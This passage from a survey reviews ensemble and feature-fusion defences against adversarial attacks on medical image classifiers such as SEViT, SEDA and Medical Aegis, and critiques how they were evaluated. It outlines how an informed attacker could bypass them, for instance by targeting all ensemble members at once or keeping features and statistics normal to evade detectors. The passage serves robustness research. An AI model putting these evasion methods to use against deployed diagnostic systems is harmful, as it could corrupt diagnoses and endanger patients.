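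Researchers disagree about how far adaptive attacks can be automated. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* argues that they can't be, since no single strategy broke all thirteen defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a tool that searches through combinations of known techniques for each new defence. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better. Language models can also write and revise attack code, which may reduce the work these tests require. Either kind of tool can show that a defence is weak, but when a search fails, as when a PGD attack fails, the defence may be robust or the attack may have been too weak.

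Claims of robustness need strong evidence because many earlier defences have failed. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker, and adaptive attacks got past all seven. Zhang and colleagues recognise only three approaches that have held up: adversarial training, mathematical certification, and randomised smoothing, which combines a model's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. Their experiments showed that "Ensemble everything everywhere" did not hold up.

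## Combining predictions

The simplest way to build a medical ensemble is to combine the classifiers' predictions without changing the classifiers themselves. This requires only each model's output, so a hospital could combine models from different suppliers.

### Averaging, voting and stacking

Suppose three models read the same chest X-ray and give pneumonia probabilities of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.45. Four common rules turn these into a single diagnosis:

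| Rule | Input | Calculation for this X-ray | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Each model's probabilities | The mean is 0.60 | Pneumonia |
| Majority voting | Each model's preferred diagnosis | One vote for pneumonia, two for healthy | Healthy |
| Weighted voting | Each model's preferred diagnosis and a fixed weight | With weights of 3, 1 and 1, pneumonia wins by 3 to 2 | Pneumonia |
| Stacking | Each model's probabilities | A second trained model reads the list 0.95, 0.40, 0.45 | Depends on what the second model has learned |

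Developers can also take a weighted average of the probabilities. They usually choose the weights by testing several combinations on images kept out of training.

In stacking, a meta-classifier learns to combine the other models' outputs by training on images with known diagnoses. It might learn that one of three models is usually right when the other two give outputs close to 0.5. Developers should train the meta-classifier on images that the other models were not trained on, because models are often overconfident about their own training images. If the meta-classifier's training images are all unaltered, it learns nothing about which model to trust under attack. It may give the most weight to a model that is very accurate on ordinary images but also the easiest to fool.

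### Lung nodules

In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020) used methods closely related to averaging to predict whether lung nodules were malignant, which is a hard task. Their images came from the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American lung cancer screening study. Three convolutional neural networks (CNNs) classified 75.1%, 75.5% and 76% of the unaltered images correctly. FGSM reduced these figures to 46.4%, 39.24% and 39.71%. A one-pixel attack, which alters a single pixel, sometimes by a lot, did little damage and left accuracy between 72.15% and 73%.

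The team trained several CNNs from different random starting weights and combined their outputs. It also added attacked images to the training set. Using both methods, accuracy was 82.27% after FGSM and 81.43% after the one-pixel attack. *Mitigating adversarial attacks on medical imaging understanding systems* (Paul, Goldgof and colleagues, 2023), a patent granted in September 2023, describes the same sequence. Each CNN trains on original and attacked images and gives a probability for a new image, and the combined probability decides the label.

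These figures are higher than any of the original CNNs achieved without an attack, so at least some of the gain is probably unrelated to robustness. Combining models can improve accuracy even when there is no attack. *Predicting nodule malignancy using a CNN ensemble approach* reports 89.45% accuracy without an attack for ensembles of CNNs and other image measurements, on nodules from the same trial.

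FGSM images may also reveal the correct label. When the only classes are benign and malignant, the attack pushes each nodule towards the wrong one. A network trained on such images with their correct labels could learn to recognise which class the perturbation pushes towards and predict the other. This would stop working once the attacker computed new perturbations on the retrained networks.

Different starting weights add little diversity to an ensemble. Boytsov and colleagues found that plain PGD could be extremely effective against ensembles that pick a member at random, if the members had only ordinary training. The members shared one architecture, and PGD found perturbations that worked on all of them.

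### SEViT: early layers vote with the last one

*Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification* (Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar, 2022) describes an ensemble built inside a single vision transformer. The transformer cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each square into a list of numbers called a patch token, then passes the tokens through 12 blocks, each of which updates every token using information from the others. A separate class token gathers information about the whole image. Normally, the classification head predicts the diagnosis from the last block's class token.

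Almalik and colleagues compared the tokens of unaltered and attacked images. The tokens differed little in the early blocks and more and more towards the end. The team reasoned that a diagnosis made from early tokens should be harder to attack, and built SEViT as follows:

1. Take a transformer pretrained on ImageNet and train it further on the medical images.
2. Attach a four-layer classifier to the patch tokens that leave each of the first five blocks, and train each of these classifiers to make the diagnosis.
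3. For a new image, collect the five early diagnoses and the one from the ordinary head, and take a majority vote.

The early classifiers use patch tokens because the class tokens at that depth were not informative enough. The team tested SEViT on two binary classification tasks, distinguishing tuberculosis from normal in a set of 7,000 chest X-rays and diabetic retinopathy from normal in a set of 3,662 retinal photographs. They used about 700 images from each set for testing.

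On chest X-rays the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the plain transformer's accuracy to 47.83%, while SEViT kept 93.62%. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.38% to 94.64%. The results on retinal photographs were less favourable:

| Attack on retinal photographs | Budget | Plain transformer | SEViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.64% | 85.62% |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 16.53% | 80.97% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 0.0% | 77.64% |
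| AutoPGD | 0.003 | 0.0% | 77.36% |
| AutoPGD | 0.01 | 0.0% | 78.33% |
| AutoPGD | 0.03 | 0.0% | 79.03% |
| Carlini-Wagner | No fixed budget | 9.00% | 78.33% |

AutoPGD is the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack. SEViT is much less accurate than the plain transformer on clean retinal photographs. It made about 105 mistakes on some 730 unaltered test photographs, compared with about 17 for the plain transformer. A clinic using SEViT would face these extra mistakes in everyday use, even if nobody ever attacked it.

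### One voter in six

Almalik and colleagues assumed a grey-box attacker, who has full access to the transformer but doesn't know about the five early classifiers. Every attack therefore targeted the ordinary head, which has one of the six votes, and affected the other five classifiers only to the extent that the perturbation transferred to them.

This explains why accuracy on retinal photographs didn't fall when the AutoPGD budget grew tenfold. The attack already made the head wrong on every image at the smallest budget, and the larger perturbations were no better aimed at the early classifiers. The 77% to 79% accuracy is roughly how often the early classifiers outvote a head that is always wrong. Accuracy that stays flat as the budget grows is a warning sign of a weak test, although gradient masking need not be the cause here.

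In a further experiment, Almalik and colleagues let the head vote with one to four randomly selected early classifiers, and they considered accuracy reasonable even with one. But two voters can only agree or tie. AutoPGD at a budget of 0.01 or 0.03 made the head wrong on every retinal photograph, so a single early classifier could at best force a tie. The reported accuracy of 42.06% at both budgets must therefore come from ties that the software settled in the early classifier's favour, and the paper gives no rule for breaking ties. The full vote has six members, so it can tie too.

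On chest X-rays, the early classifiers did somewhat worse as the perturbation budget grew, evidently because some of the perturbation transferred to them. When four of them voted alongside the head, accuracy under AutoPGD was 94.89% at a budget of 0.003, 92.14% at 0.01 and 87.30% at 0.03.

The headline result on chest X-rays also depends on an attack that was probably too weak. The Carlini-Wagner attack sets no maximum size for the perturbation, so it should succeed on nearly every image when the network is undefended and the attacker has its weights, but here it failed on almost half. Almalik and colleagues set the weight that balances distortion against success to 2 and allowed at most 4,000 steps. Better settings might have made the attack succeed more often, in which case the starting figure in the rise from 47.83% to 93.62% is too high.

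An attacker who knew the whole system would add the losses of all six classifiers and follow the gradient of the sum. Everything before the vote is differentiable, so one backward pass would compute that gradient. SEViT's full vote also uses no random noise, which should make a direct attack easier. The six classifiers are not fully separate either, because tokens from the first block feed every later block. A perturbation that changes those tokens substantially could affect all six.

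Such an attack may still be harder than an attack on the head alone, because the perturbation has to work at several depths at once, but how much harder is unknown. Almalik and colleagues cite an earlier attack on vision transformers that targets intermediate representations together with the final class token, which is close to what the test would require. They expected the random selection of classifiers to help against a white-box attacker, but they tested it only in the grey-box setting and left a white-box evaluation to future work.

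### SEDA: an ensemble distilled into one network

SEViT is also very large. Each early classifier has about 625 million parameters, more than seven times as many as the transformer. In *SEDA*, Imam, Almakky and colleagues (2023) aimed to make SEViT smaller and more robust on the same chest X-rays. They replaced the early classifiers with small CNNs, each with two convolutional layers, and trained these on both attacked and unaltered images. They then trained a single five-layer CNN to reproduce the ensemble's output probabilities.

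The last step is defensive distillation, a method that the Carlini-Wagner attack had defeated years earlier. This step makes the final SEDA model a single network rather than an ensemble, so an attacker can run standard PGD on it. The network has 27.79 million parameters and is about 70 times smaller than a SEViT with three early classifiers.

These are the accuracies at a budget of 0.03, where each SEViT version has three early classifiers:

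| System | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 96.38% | 55.65% | 32.62% | 23.77% |
| SEViT | 95.36% | 84.64% | 82.75% | 81.30% |
| SEViT with small CNNs | 96.23% | 87.39% | 85.22% | 84.93% |
| Plain transformer, distilled | 94.71% | 84.64% | 86.67% | 90.87% |
| SEDA | 94.86% | 89.86% | 90.87% | 92.46% |

The distilled plain transformer had no ensemble and no adversarial training, yet it did better than SEViT under PGD and AutoPGD. An ordinary small CNN would have almost no accuracy left if AutoPGD attacked it directly at this perturbation budget. The most likely explanation is that the team computed the perturbations on the original transformer and they transfer poorly to a small CNN with a different design.

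SEDA's results support this reading. AutoPGD is the strongest of the three attacks, yet it did the least damage. At the smaller budget of 0.003, SEDA's accuracy was 96.38% under FGSM and 96.09% under both PGD and AutoPGD, higher than its 94.86% on unaltered images. A perturbation computed to mislead SEDA would not raise its accuracy. The extra training on attacked images may have helped with these perturbations, but that is little evidence that it would help with new ones.

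Imam and colleagues also considered model extraction, in which an attacker sends images to a system, records its outputs and trains a copy on them. The copy of SEDA reached 81.86% accuracy on unaltered images, and the copy of the original SEViT reached 84.43%. They treat the lower figure as an advantage for SEDA, but the difference is less than three percentage points, and an attacker could use either copy as a substitute model for computing perturbations.

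No adaptive attack on SEViT or SEDA appears to have been published. *On enhancing the robustness of Vision Transformers* (2023), which proposes another defence for medical images, uses SEViT as its baseline and also describes the evidence for SEViT as grey-box. SEViT and SEDA resist an attacker who has the original transformer and knows nothing else. Their robust accuracy against a better-informed attacker could be anywhere from zero to the published figures.

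### Disagreement as an alarm

A system can use disagreement between its members to detect an attack instead of outvoting it. Almalik and colleagues expected the six SEViT classifiers to agree on an unaltered image, and the head to disagree with the others on an attacked one. They measured disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ. For probabilities q and p it is:

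D(q, p) = Σ q · ln(q/p)

The sum runs over the possible diagnoses. The divergence depends on the order of q and p, so six classifiers give 30 divergences, arranged in a six-by-six table with zeros on the diagonal. To reduce the table to a single number, the system squares every entry, adds the squares and takes the square root. If the result exceeds a chosen threshold, the system reports an attack.

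Suppose the five early classifiers all give tuberculosis a probability of 0.9, and the head gives it 0.1. Each divergence between the head and an early classifier is 1.76. There are ten of these, five in each direction, so the result is 1.76 × √10, or 5.56. Now suppose all six classifiers favour tuberculosis, but one early classifier gives it a probability of 0.6 and the other five classifiers give it 0.9. The result is 0.86. A threshold of 2 would flag the first image and accept the second.

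Almalik and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.93 for detecting PGD, BIM, AutoPGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks that had fooled the plain transformer, meaning that an attacked image showed more disagreement than an unaltered one about 93% of the time. The average was 0.76 for FGSM on retinal photographs. Detection was also poor at small perturbation budgets when the team counted unsuccessful attacks, but this matters less because those images did no harm.

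The attacker was again unaware of the early classifiers. An attacker who knew about them could defeat both the vote and the alarm with one perturbation that made all six classifiers confidently agree on the wrong diagnosis. Their disagreement would then be close to zero, so it would not trigger the alarm. He and colleagues had already done this to the ensemble of specialists on handwritten digits.

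The classifiers can also disagree when there is no attack. SEViT's early classifiers are less accurate than its head on retinal photographs, so they will sometimes contradict it on an unaltered image. Flagging such an image could still be useful if it sent a difficult case to a specialist.

### Detectors that combine a CNN with a random forest

Two recent X-ray systems combine a CNN with a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. Both systems only detect whether someone has attacked the image. Neither makes a diagnosis, so their accuracy can't be compared with SEViT's.

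In *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN-Based Medical Diagnostics Against Adversarial Perturbations*, Chahid, Chahid and colleagues (2026) combine a CNN and a random forest of 200 trees to detect attacked X-rays. The CNN takes the pixels as input, while the forest uses statistics that a perturbation might disturb, such as the skewness of the brightness values, the spread of energy across fine and coarse detail, and the roughness of the image. Each model outputs a probability of attack. The system adds 0.4 times the CNN's probability to 0.6 times the forest's and raises an alarm if the total is 0.5 or above. The study used a collection of 14,410 X-rays and a test set split evenly between unaltered and attacked images.

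The team says stacking inspired the design, and correctly defines stacking as training a meta-classifier on the base models' predictions. However, the system is a weighted average with two fixed weights, chosen by a search on validation images.

The ensemble did slightly better than its CNN alone, with an AUC of 0.863 compared with 0.842 at a budget of 0.003, and 0.919 compared with 0.901 at 0.006. It raised 108 false alarms, while the CNN raised 138 and the forest 113. It missed 244 attacked images, and the forest missed 313. Chahid and colleagues also report an AUC of only 0.700 for an adversarially trained CNN at the larger budget, but that comparison is hard to interpret because there is no reason to expect a model trained to give the right diagnosis despite a perturbation to be good at detecting one.

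*A Hybrid Ensemble Approach for Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, a preprint on 12,677 X-rays, reports higher figures for the same kind of combination. At a perturbation budget of 0.02, the ensemble was 97.4% accurate and missed 15 attacks, compared with 38 for the forest alone. But larger perturbations are easier to detect, and an attacker has little reason to use one that large, since Ma and colleagues needed a budget of only about 0.004 to defeat undefended medical models. Chahid and colleagues' detector did considerably worse at budgets near that size.

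Chahid and colleagues state that their attack was not adaptive. The attacker had the CNN's gradients but did not know about the statistical part. They also call random forests inherently resistant to gradient attacks, but a forest can still be easy to fool even if it has no useful gradient.

The weights give an attacker an easier option. If a perturbation drives the CNN's probability of attack to zero, the forest's probability must reach 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, for the system to flag the image. The attacker could also add a term to the loss that keeps the image's statistics close to their original values. Gradient descent can control skewness and roughness because they are smooth functions of the pixels. Chahid and colleagues list a version of this attack as future work.

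### Hiding an attack among normal features

Researchers had already carried out this kind of attack on detectors that examine a network's internal features. The detectors that Ma and colleagues tested could separate attacked from unaltered medical images almost perfectly, and Yao, He and colleagues (2020) explain why in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*. A conventional attack pushes the features in a fixed direction that raises the score of the wrong class. It continues after the diagnosis has flipped, so the features end up far outside the range that real images produce. If genuine pneumonia X-rays give some feature a value between 2 and 4, for example, the attack might push it to 20. The network then makes the wrong diagnosis with very high confidence, but the extreme feature value makes the image easy to detect.

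To evade detection, the team adds a second term to the attack's loss that rewards features resembling those of unaltered images in the target class, at several layers of the network. In the example, the attack would still produce the diagnosis of pneumonia, but the added term would favour keeping the feature between 2 and 4. The term can be added to any white-box attack. In the conference version, *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint* (2021), the team tested it on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, and it evaded a range of leading detectors more efficiently than competing adaptive attacks.

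Medical images may give an attacker more freedom to manipulate a network's features than everyday photographs do. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), a later extension of the work, used attacks to move features as far as possible and found that medical features were more vulnerable than natural ones. An attacker can use this freedom to move features back to their normal values as well as to push them far away.

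### Medical Aegis and its adaptive test

Yao, He and Zhou (2021), in *Medical Aegis*, then tried to build a detector that would survive such attacks. They first repeated the attack on older detectors, using PGD with the added term on a ResNet-50 that classified retinal photographs. The table gives the AUC for telling attacked images from unaltered ones, and the share of attacks each detector caught when its threshold was set to reject 10% of unaltered images:

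| Detector | AUC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.575 | 0.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.052 | 0.0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.828 | 43.5% |
| Classifiers on every layer, logits added | 0.588 | 33.8% |
| Medical Aegis | 1.00 | 100% |

The first three detectors use different measures of how unusual an image's features are, and average the result over all layers. The fourth is an ensemble much like SEViT's, with a classifier on each layer, but its classifiers look for attacks rather than disease. All four failed despite combining many layers. The AUC of 0.052 means the detector nearly always rated the attacked image as more normal than the real one.

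Medical Aegis has two parts. The first, Cushion, compresses the image as a JPEG, which removes some of the fine detail that perturbations rely on. The second, Shield, is a detector that uses features from shallow and deep layers together. Each diagnosis has its own Shield, which checks whether the features belong to a genuine image with that diagnosis. During training, an attack repeatedly alters images from other classes to make them pass as genuine, and the Shield learns to reject them.

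The choice of layers is based on an experiment in which Yao and colleagues used attacks with a budget of 4/256 to raise the average feature value at different depths of a ResNet-50. The attacks raised it by up to 481% just before the head and 73.4% at the tenth block, but only 7.14% at the first. The experiment is also relevant to SEViT. Because the attacks targeted each layer directly, the results are better evidence that early features are hard to change than the distances Almalik and colleagues measured. However, the results come from a different kind of network than SEViT's, and a classifier attached to an early layer might still change its prediction after a small change in the features.

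For the adaptive test, the attacker knew the Shield's parameters and minimised the sum of two losses, one that favoured a wrong diagnosis and one that penalised detection. The attack had a budget of 16/256, ran for 100 steps and used a smooth approximation to pass gradients through the JPEG compression. Across two network designs and two kinds of image, the lowest AUC for the complete system was 0.987. When Yao and colleagues trained a Shield on a single layer of a VGG-16 network, the same kind of attack reduced the AUC to 0.419 for the deepest layer they tested, while the AUC for the shallowest was 0.999.

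This test is far better than those of SEViT and the random-forest detectors because the attack targeted the diagnosis and the detector together. But two of its results suggest that a stronger attack exists. The team tried to strengthen the attack by shrinking its steps in the second half of the run. Against the Shield without compression, this version was easier to detect in all four comparisons, and in one of them the AUC rose from 0.906 to 0.925. The attack's settings therefore affected the results, and the team spent little time searching for better ones.

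A conventional attack also did better than the adaptive ones. On retinal photographs, the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner reduced the complete system's AUC to 0.923 with ResNet-50 and 0.936 with VGG-16, though it wasn't designed to avoid detection. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this drop and guess that the Shield may overfit to the adaptive attacks it was trained on. The two kinds of attack used different distance measures, so they aren't directly comparable. An obvious next step would be to add a term for avoiding the Shield to the Carlini-Wagner attack. Someone else should run a test of that sort before anyone accepts the claim that Medical Aegis is the first defence to handle strong adaptive attacks on medical images.

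### How many alarms would be real?

Even a detector that never misses an attack can be of little use if attacks are rare. Suppose a screening service processes 500 images a day, and an attacker alters one image in 10,000, or one every 20 days. Both numbers are assumptions, and the second may be too high, given that no attack on a working clinical system is on public record. If the detector catches every attack, the outcome depends on how often it raises an alarm for an unaltered image:

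| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | False alarms per real attack | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 5 | 100 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 10 | 9% |

Yao and colleagues measured how many attacks the detectors caught at the 10% rate. At that setting, staff would investigate 1,000 clean images for each attacked one. Chahid and colleagues warn about alarm fatigue among radiologists, and with this many false alarms, staff would probably stop checking carefully.

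Half of the alarms would be real only if the false-alarm rate were about 0.01%, or one unaltered image in 10,000. A developer can usually lower the rate by raising the threshold, but the detector then misses more attacks. A rate that low is also difficult to demonstrate. If a detector raised no false alarms on 700 test images, about as many as SEViT was tested on for each task, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%, which would mean two false alarms a day.

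How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alarm. If a radiologist reads every image anyway, an alarm only means that they should read that image without relying on the model. In a service with no human reader, a 10% false-alarm rate would send 50 photographs a day to a specialist, which might be affordable and would probably catch some ordinary mistakes too. Alarms are more likely to be correct for an insurer looking for fraud, because manipulated claims are more common than sabotage. If 1% of the images were altered, about 9% of the alarms from a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate would be correct. That could justify asking for the original file, but not accusing a dermatologist of fraud.

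## Combining features

Feature fusion joins models before any of them makes a diagnosis, so the developer needs access to the internals of every model. A hospital could rarely fuse products from different suppliers, because commercial products normally return only a result.

### From several extractors to one head

Most fusion systems follow the same steps:

1. Several extractors process the same image. They are usually networks with ImageNet pretraining whose original heads the developer has removed.
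2. The system concatenates the features, which means that it writes the lists one after another. The 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and the 1,024 of a DenseNet-121 become a single list of 3,072.
3. An optional step shortens the list.
4. One head, trained on the joined features of images with known diagnoses, gives the answer.

Developers often leave the extractors fixed and train only the head. This saves a lot of computation, since the system extracts each training image's features only once. It also lets them use a classical classifier as the head, such as a random forest or a support vector machine (SVM), which is trained to find the boundary that separates the classes by the widest margin.

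A common method for step 3 is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the combinations of features that vary most across the training images and discards the rest. *Enhancing resilience against adversarial attacks in medical imaging* uses PCA to shorten the features of a ResNet152V2 for training on original and attacked images. PCA removes any part of a perturbation's effect that falls in the discarded combinations. However, PCA is linear, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly and aim the perturbation at the combinations that remain.

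### Fusion with a linear head

Suppose three extractors produce the feature lists f₁, f₂ and f₃. A linear head multiplies every feature by a weight and adds up the results, so its score splits into one part per extractor plus a constant:

score = w₁·f₁ + w₂·f₂ + w₃·f₃ + b

Each part is the score that its extractor would produce with its own linear head. The fused system is therefore a weighted sum of three models, and the formula for averaging scores applies to it.

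Training does make a difference, though, because each member of an ordinary ensemble is trained to make the diagnosis alone, whereas the parts of a fused system only have to add up to the right answer. One head might give a pneumonia X-ray a score of +3 by adding +1 from each of three extractors, while another might reach the same score from contributions of +2.8, +0.1 and +0.1. An attacker can almost ignore two of the extractors in the second system. Training on unaltered images does little to favour the even split.

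### What concatenation does to a perturbation

Suppose a perturbation with an L2 length of 1 can move each of three extractors' features by at most 2. Concatenation adds the squared distances, so the joint features can move by at most √(2² + 2² + 2²), or about 3.46. Concatenation alone can never make the features less sensitive, because the joint features always move at least as far as any single extractor's. If a perturbation shifts one extractor's features by 2 and leaves the other two unchanged, the joint features still move by 2.

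A longer movement is not automatically worse, because images with different diagnoses also lie further apart in the joint list. Say that a typical pneumonia X-ray and a typical healthy one are 5 apart in each extractor's features. In the joint list they are √(3 × 5²), or 8.66, apart. If the head places its boundary halfway between them, an attacker has to move the features by half that distance:

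| Extractors | Distance between the diagnoses | Largest movement per unit of perturbation | Smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Three that respond to the same change | 8.66 | 3.46 | 1.25 |
| Three that respond to changes at right angles | 8.66 | 2 | 2.17 |

In the second row, fusion increases both distances by the same factor, so there is no gain. In the third, the attacker has to split the perturbation among the extractors, so the joint features move by at most 2 per unit of perturbation, compared with the general limit of 3.46. The gain is a factor of √3, the same as for averaging three linear scores with orthogonal gradients. Extractors that share ImageNet pretraining and medical training images are probably closer to the second row than to the third.

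### What the head can add

A head could also help by giving little weight to features that a small perturbation easily changes. Training on unaltered images does not teach it to do this, because these features often predict the diagnosis well. Training on attacked images can, but then the improvement comes from the training and might also appear with a single extractor.

Replacing a linear head with a random forest may only hide the gradient. SVMs differ slightly because their scores are smooth functions of the features. A linear SVM is another weighted sum, and the popular version with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel scores an image by its similarity to stored training examples. Developers often train the SVM in a separate library that cannot pass gradients back to the extractors, but an attacker can write out the SVM's formula and connect it to them.

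The gradient of an RBF kernel can shrink to almost zero. Similarity falls rapidly with distance, so if an attack moves the features far from every stored example, all the similarities approach zero and the score stops changing. PGD would then stall, perhaps without having changed a correct diagnosis, even though a smaller shift in a better direction might have changed it.

### Weights that depend on the image

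Attention-weighted fusion averages the feature lists instead of concatenating them, and computes new weights for every image. A small layer reads all the lists and gives each extractor a relevance score, a. Softmax turns these scores into weights:

α = softmax(a₁, a₂, a₃)

fused features = α₁f₁ + α₂f₂ + α₃f₃

The lists must have the same length, so the system first converts them to a common size. With relevance scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

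In principle, the attention layer could learn to lower the weight of an extractor that a perturbation has disturbed, but the weights depend on the pixels, so an attacker can change them too. A perturbation that reversed the relevance scores would raise the third extractor's weight from 0.09 to 0.67, and the attacker would then mainly need to fool that extractor. If it were the most fragile of the three, the system would be weaker than a plain average. Attention layers are smooth, so an ordinary gradient attack on the whole system can find such perturbations.

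Luthra, Palaniappan and Arockiam (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Brain Tumor Detection in Multi-Modal MRI Using Hybrid Deep Learning*, use a more elaborate form called cross-attention, in which one set of features determines how much weight the system gives each part of another. They use it to combine the features of a CNN and a transformer with radiomic features, which are hand-designed measures of a tumour's shape, brightness and texture. Some of the training images contain random noise and some contain FGSM perturbations. They plan to test robustness against FGSM, Gaussian noise and changes in intensity. Only FGSM is adversarial, and the model is trained on it, so good results on these tests would not show how the system copes with PGD.

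### MEFF and new attacks

*MEFF* (Model Ensemble Feature Fusion), by Alzubaidi, AL-Dulaimi and colleagues (2024), applies concatenation to an unusually wide range of tasks. According to its abstract, the system joins the features of several deep networks and trains classical machine-learning classifiers on the result. The experiments covered six medical applications, with 2D and 3D images, greyscale and colour images, and both two-way and multi-label classification. The abstract reports high performance against three types of attack in all six applications, but it does not name the attacks or their budgets, give accuracy figures or state whether the attacker knew about the fusion.

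Another key advantage of MEFF, according to the abstract, is that it can incorporate a wide range of attacks without training from scratch, whereas adversarial training is inflexible towards new ones. Presumably the developer would perturb some images with the new attack, extract their features, perhaps add an extractor trained on them, and retrain only the head. This would take little time or computation. It could help against an attacker who relies on a published tool or on perturbations computed for a substitute model.

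An attacker who adapts to the update is harder to stop. Retraining the head does not change how sensitive the old extractors are, so the attacker can still try to alter a healthy X-ray so that its joint features match those of a pneumonia X-ray, which would defeat any head. Adding an extractor makes this harder, and how much harder depends on how different it is from the others.

The attacker can also rerun the same attack on the updated system and obtain perturbations that the new head was not trained on. An experiment would have to include this second round to support the claim about new attacks.

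### Adding hand-designed features

Some systems combine a network's features with measurements that a programmer specified in advance. The histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) divides an image into small cells and records how strongly the edges in each cell run in each direction. Here, "gradients" are changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels, not gradients of a loss. Local binary patterns (LBP) compare each pixel with its eight neighbours, record a 1 for each brighter neighbour and a 0 for each darker one, and count how often each eight-digit code occurs. Developers hope that a perturbation aimed at a network will leave these measurements nearly unchanged.

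Four studies of this kind use different types of images. *Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion* (Lal, Rehman and colleagues, 2021) addresses the grading of diabetic retinopathy. *A Two Stream Fusion Assisted Deep Learning Framework for Stomach Diseases Classification* (Amin, Shah and colleagues, 2022) uses images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera. *FRNet* (Neha, Chaturvedi and Shafique, 2024) covers the classification of malaria cells. *Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles* (Ali, Basha and colleagues, 2025) presents AFFETDS, which is designed to detect manipulated tumours.

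| Study | Images | Features joined | Perturbations | Attacker's knowledge | Direct attack on the fused system? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lal and colleagues | 1,000 retinal photographs, expanded to 6,497 | DarkNet-53, HOG, LBP and a fractal texture measure | FGSM, DeepFool, speckle noise | DarkNet-53, not the fusion | None shown |
| Amin and colleagues | Kvasir endoscopy images in three classes | ResNet-101, SqueezeNet, LBP | FGSM, salt-and-pepper noise | At most a base network | No |
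| Neha and colleagues | Malaria cells | A CNN, HOG, LBP, SIFT, KAZE | FGSM, PGD | Abstract does not specify | Abstract does not specify |
| Ali and colleagues | 1,378 brain MRI scans | ResNet-50, HOG | Inserted and removed tumours | Nothing about the detector | No result in the main text |

### Retinal photographs

Lal and colleagues first attacked DarkNet-53, a convolutional network, on its own. It correctly graded all the unaltered photographs but none of those altered by FGSM or by DeepFool, an attack that makes the smallest change it can find to push an image across the nearest decision boundary. It correctly graded 10% of the photographs with speckle noise. After they trained it on a mixture of original and altered images, its accuracy on a similar mixture was 92%.

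Lal and colleagues present speckle noise as a new adversarial attack, but it multiplies each pixel by a random factor without using the model's gradients. The changes are also large. At the default variance of 0.5 that the paper gives, a pixel with a value of 0.4 typically changes by about 0.28, nine times the common limit on perturbations of 8/255.

They then trained three kinds of head on different sets of features, including k-nearest neighbours (KNN), which gives an image the diagnosis of the training examples most like it:

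| Features | SVM | KNN | Ensemble of classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkNet-53 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 90.3% |
| Hand-designed | 82.3% | 84.1% | 85.5% |
| All joined | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

The paper describes the fusion results as robust but does not specify how many of the test images had been altered, or by which method. Some probably had been altered, since DarkNet-53 alone classified every unaltered image correctly. Even if all of them had been, the attacks demonstrated in the paper targeted DarkNet-53 and did not target three other sets of measurements included in the joined features.

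The jump to 99.9% may have other causes. Lal and colleagues flipped and rotated 1,000 images to make 6,497, and they do not explain how they kept versions of the same photograph from appearing in both the training and the test data. If some did, the head could score well by recognising the photograph. The results for the three grades add up to 6,643 images, more than the whole collection, which suggests that the scores do not come from a separate test set. The FGSM images may also have revealed the correct label, which could have happened in the lung nodule experiments too.

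It is also not obvious why the texture measure should help against noise. Lal and colleagues describe it as both immune to noise and sensitive to it, in adjacent sentences.

### Endoscopy images

In their endoscopy study, Amin and colleagues joined the features of ResNet-101, SqueezeNet and LBP into a list of 12,850 numbers and tried several classifiers on it. The best results were 94.7% on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and 99.6% on FGSM images. The abstract reports an accuracy of 96.30% on images vulnerable to attack, but the conclusion links that figure to adversarial training and reports the fusion results separately.

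A serious attack, computed to mislead the system, should do more damage than random specks, but here FGSM did less. Amin and colleagues altered the images before extracting the features, so FGSM did not use the gradient of the fused system. The heads were apparently also trained on images with the same type of alteration as the test images. The experiment shows that a classifier can adapt to a fixed kind of noise, which could be valuable for poor-quality images, but it does not show that the classifier can resist an attacker.

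### Malaria cells, and whether hand-designed features are robust

FRNet passes hand-designed features through a small network and combines the output with a CNN's features. Besides HOG and LBP, it uses SIFT and KAZE, two methods that find distinctive points in an image and describe the area around them. Neha and colleagues tested it with a simple CNN, an EfficientNet and a MobileNet, and found that it reduced the impact of attacks by up to 67% compared with the same network alone. A thesis that includes this work, *Securing deep learning models processing medical images against adversarial attacks*, also demonstrates BIM and Carlini-Wagner attacks on malaria cells.

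The 67% is a best case and could mean two things. Suppose an attack cut a CNN's accuracy from 95% to 15%, a loss of 80 points. If FRNet removed 67% of the loss, its accuracy would be about 69%. If it recovered 67 percentage points, its accuracy would be 82%. More importantly, the meaning of either figure depends on which model the team used to compute the perturbations. If they used the plain CNN, the result measures how poorly the perturbations transfer to a system with extra inputs.

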